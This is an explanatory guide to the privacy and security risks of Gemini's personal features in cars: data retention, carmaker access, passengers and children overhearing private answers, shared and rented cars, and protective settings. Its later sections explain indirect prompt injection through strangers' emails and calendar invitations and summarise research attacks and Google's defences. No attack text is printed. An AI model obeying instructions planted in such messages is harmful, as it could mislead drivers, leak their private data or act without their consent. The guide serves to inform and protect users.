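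| The saved chat, with what Gemini took from the email | 18 months, to June 2028 | Delete the chat in Gemini |
| A copy that a human reviewer has read | Up to three years, to about December 2029 | The driver can't |
| The destination in Maps | Depends on the account's Maps and location settings | Delete it there |
| Anything a model learned from the chat | Google gives no limit | Delete the chat before Google uses it |

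A driver who wants to remove an appointment has to delete the email, the Gemini chat and the destination in Maps separately, because deleting one leaves the others in place.

By default, Google uses transcripts of what the driver says to improve its services, including for training, but it doesn't use the audio recordings.

### What the driver loses with Keep Activity off

Turning Keep Activity off is the strongest way to limit Google's use of future chats, but it also disables the most features. On Android, the only connected apps that still work are Phone, Messages, WhatsApp and Utilities (which handles things like alarms and phone settings). Gemini also can't get public information from Maps, YouTube, Google Flights or Google Hotels, though it can still use Google Search.

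In the car, Gemini couldn't look up a hotel booking, suggest a restaurant using Maps, or play a particular album on Spotify. A driver who knows a flight number might still get the flight's status through Search.

Google describes these limits for Android phones in general and doesn't explain what happens to a simple spoken request such as "Navigate to 12 Mill Road" in Android Auto. Drivers may want to test this while parked before giving up the setting. They can always enter the address directly in Maps.

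Turning Keep Activity off doesn't delete earlier chats, so the driver has to delete them separately. Turning it back on restores Gemini's access to every app that was connected before. A driver who turned it off mainly to keep Gemini out of their email should also disconnect Google Workspace. Otherwise, turning Keep Activity back on to use Maps would reconnect Gmail too.

### What reaches the carmaker

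Google doesn't mention carmakers in the notice, which leaves open whether they receive Gemini data. With Android Auto, the assistant runs on the phone, so the carmaker has no obvious need for the contents of an email. This is an inference from the design and doesn't guarantee that the carmaker receives no such data.

Cars with Google built-in are harder to judge because Gemini can read the battery level and turn on the heater, so it must exchange at least some data with the car's own systems. What the carmaker records about those exchanges depends on its privacy policy, which the driver can check before signing in.

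Carmakers can also learn about a trip without Gemini, since many new cars have their own satellite positioning and mobile connection. Gemini's settings would not stop a car from recording that it spent an hour outside a clinic. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without proper consent.

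### Who in the car can ask

Google says Gemini on Android Auto is available to anyone in the vehicle, including children. A passenger could ask about the driver's next appointment or tell Gemini to call someone, and everyone would hear the reply.

Voice Match, which lets a phone recognize its owner's voice, may not stop a passenger from getting personal answers from Gemini. Google says Gemini's hands-free help depends on the "Hey Google" and Voice Match settings, so a phone might ignore a passenger who says "Hey Google". But Google doesn't say that Gemini checks the speaker's voice before giving a personal answer in the car. A passenger can also press the microphone button on the screen, or speak after the driver has started the assistant.

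The second is the phone's lock. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* explains that Gemini asks the user to unlock the phone before it answers with personal content, such as a calendar. Google doesn't say on that page whether this applies when the phone is running Android Auto. Always requiring an unlock would protect the driver's privacy but could lead them to handle the phone while driving, which Android Auto is meant to prevent.

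Drivers can test their own setup in a minute while parked. With the phone connected and locked, they can ask a passenger to press the voice button and say, "What's on the calendar tomorrow?" If Gemini answers, neither protection works in that situation. If it refuses, the test is worth repeating with the phone unlocked, because the result may differ.

In cars with Google built-in, the older Google Assistant has a similar weakness. Google warns that when the Assistant's "personal results" setting is on, anyone in the car can see and tap the suggested destinations and media on the screen. The separate switch planned for Personal Intelligence in these cars won't necessarily check who is speaking.

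### Private details read aloud

Google's guardrail for sensitive subjects applies only to unprompted assumptions. It should stop Gemini from suggesting a pharmacy because of a prescription in Gmail. It gives much less protection when a driver asks, "Where am I going at three?" with a colleague in the passenger seat. If the calendar entry reads "Oncology, Dr Patel", a correct answer reveals the appointment to the colleague without Gemini assuming anything.

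Many other details are awkward to reveal even if they aren't sensitive in the usual sense. Gemini could mention a job interview in front of the driver's manager, or a receipt for a birthday present in front of the person the present is for. Venkatachary describes a known mistake in which the model suggests an anniversary dinner with the user's former partner, which would be worse if spoken aloud.

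The easiest precaution is to write calendar entries that would be harmless if a passenger heard them. "3:30, Hillcrest" is enough to remind the driver of a clinic appointment, though Gemini could still find the department's name in the clinic's emails. When taking passengers, the driver can start navigation with a street address before anyone gets in and leave other questions about the day until later.

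### Children

Personal Intelligence is only for adults, but a child in the back seat can talk to an adult's Gemini. Google warns that children may hear unsuitable content and advises parents to remind them that Gemini is an AI tool, not a person. The reminder matters more now that the assistant chats naturally instead of responding to set commands.

For cars with Google built-in, Google has added filters for inappropriate content, but it says that they aren't perfect and that drivers use Gemini with children in the car at their own risk. Drivers can turn the assistant off in the car's settings while parked.

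Children's questions can also end up in the parent's account. Gemini can't reliably detect when someone other than the account holder is asking. If it can use past chats, a child's questions about dinosaurs might later lead it to suggest dinosaur museums when the parent asks for ideas for a weekend away with friends. Deleting the chat stops Gemini from using it to personalize answers.

Google asks users to get permission before recording other people in a Gemini Live chat. Few drivers will think to ask when a friend joins in from the passenger seat, but the saved transcript could include the friend's words.

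### Borrowed, shared and rented cars

Android Auto makes lending a car fairly simple because the personal data is on the phone or in its owner's account. When a friend borrows the car and connects their own phone, Gemini works with the friend's account. The risk is greater when the driver leaves a connected phone in the car with passengers, for example while going into a shop.

When a driver starts the car in the driveway, wireless Android Auto may connect to a partner's phone just inside the house. Gemini would then use the partner's email and calendar instead of the driver's. The car's screen usually shows which phone is connected, and the driver can switch phones there before leaving.

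Rental cars can keep a phone's name, and sometimes its contacts and recent calls, after the phone disconnects. Before returning one, the driver should delete the phone from the car's list of paired devices. In a rental with Google built-in, they should also sign out of their Google account. Anyone selling a car with Google built-in should reset it to its factory settings.

### Why a stranger's email can affect Gemini

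Anyone who knows a person's address can send them an email, and many calendars show invitations that the owner hasn't accepted, so Gemini may read text that a stranger wrote when it searches for an appointment.

Prompt injection is possible because the driver's question and the contents of the emails reach the language model as text in the same input. Training teaches the model to follow the user and to treat emails as information, but no hard barrier separates instructions from information. If an attacker words an email so that the model takes part of it as an instruction, the model may do what the attacker wants.

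An attack could have three kinds of result:

- Gemini gives a false answer, such as the wrong address.
- Gemini reveals private information to someone else.
- Gemini takes an action the driver didn't ask for.

The third depends on which tools the assistant has, such as calling, messaging and navigation.

### What researchers have shown

The best-known study of Gemini is *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair. They tested Google's assistants on the web and on phones, using ordinary things a stranger can send, such as emails and calendar invitations. They demonstrated 14 attacks, whose results included spam, stolen data, video streamed without permission, and control of home devices.

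The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk, using their own method, which combined how practical an attack was with how much harm it could do. They reported their findings to Google before publishing, and Google added protections. The researchers then rated the remaining risk between very low and medium.

That is a large improvement, but it applies only to the attacks the researchers had found. In January 2026, five months after the study, the security company Miggo reported that an attacker could still use a calendar invitation, the same feature involved in the earlier study, to make Gemini expose details of a user's private meetings. Google fixed that weakness too.

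In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers repeatedly attacked Gemini with methods that adapted to its defences. Some defences that had worked well against a fixed set of attacks did much worse against these adaptive ones. Training the model on examples of attacks made it more resistant but not immune. The researchers also found that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer, so newer versions of Gemini may still be vulnerable.

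All this research shows what skilled people can do, but not how often criminals attack ordinary users this way. A typical driver is probably much more likely to hear about an outdated appointment than one planted by an attacker.

### Google's defences and the car

In June 2025, Google described several layers of protection against malicious instructions in emails and files. Separate models look for these instructions. Google also adds reminders for Gemini to keep to the user's task and removes suspicious links from its answers. Users must confirm some risky actions, and Gemini notifies them when Google has blocked an attack. For Personal Intelligence, Venkatachary said only that Google had "done work to increase resistance to prompt injections", and gave no test results.

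Using several layers of defense makes sense because each can catch attacks that another misses, but some suit a laptop better than a car. A driver can't safely read a security notice or open the source of an answer on the road. Asking for confirmation works less well if the driver says "yes" out of habit while changing lanes. Removing suspicious links matters less when the driver is listening and has nothing to click.

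The 2025 and January 2026 studies came before Personal Intelligence reached Android Auto, so it is unproven whether Google's defences work as well in the car. This will matter more in cars with Google built-in because Gemini can control parts of the car, though Google's examples are modest, such as the heater and defroster.

Permissions give the driver some control over Gemini's actions. Google lets users block an action or allow it once, for the rest of the chat, or always. "Allow once" is the safest choice that still lets Gemini act. The driver should set this on the phone before leaving, and use "Always allow" only for actions that could do little harm if a stranger caused them.

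Some false emails contain no hidden instructions. If someone pretending to be a clinic writes that an appointment has moved, Gemini could repeat the false address, just as a person might. Defences against prompt injection may not catch this, because the model is doing what the driver asked. Warning signs include an unexpected new address, a phone number the driver didn't ask for, or a request to confirm an action the driver didn't start. It is safest to refuse and open the original email once parked.

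### Settings that reduce the risks

None of these steps requires giving up Gemini altogether, though the last one comes close. They start with those that cost the least.

| Step | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the audio setting off | Google's use of voice recordings to improve its services | Nothing for the driver |
| Don't send feedback on private answers | Reviewers' access to emails and photos | Google is less likely to learn about the mistake |
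| Set automatic deletion to 3 months | The time Google keeps chats that nobody has reviewed | Gemini can't recall older conversations |
| Use neutral names in Calendar | What passengers hear | A little care when adding entries |
| Have Google Calendar add invitations only from known senders | Strangers' access to the calendar | Some genuine invitations need accepting by hand |
| Choose "Allow once" for actions | Actions a stranger might cause | An extra confirmation each time |
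| Turn off past chats | Old conversations coming up in the car | No answers about yesterday's coffee shop |
| Disconnect Google Photos | Inferences from faces, places and dates in pictures | No licence plate or car wash from a photo |
| Disconnect Google Workspace | What all three parties can get from email and appointments | No answers about bookings or appointments |
| Turn off Keep Activity | Training on future chats and most human review | Personal Intelligence, and much of Gemini's ordinary usefulness in the car |

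The calendar setting is only a partial defence, because the invitation usually also arrives by email and Gemini can search Gmail. Disconnecting Google Workspace cuts off Gemini's access to both the calendar and Gmail, but does not delete earlier chats.

For a single trip with a colleague or client, the driver can use their phone to disconnect Google Workspace and turn off past chats before leaving, then turn both back on afterwards. This takes about a minute, but the driver has to remember to do it.
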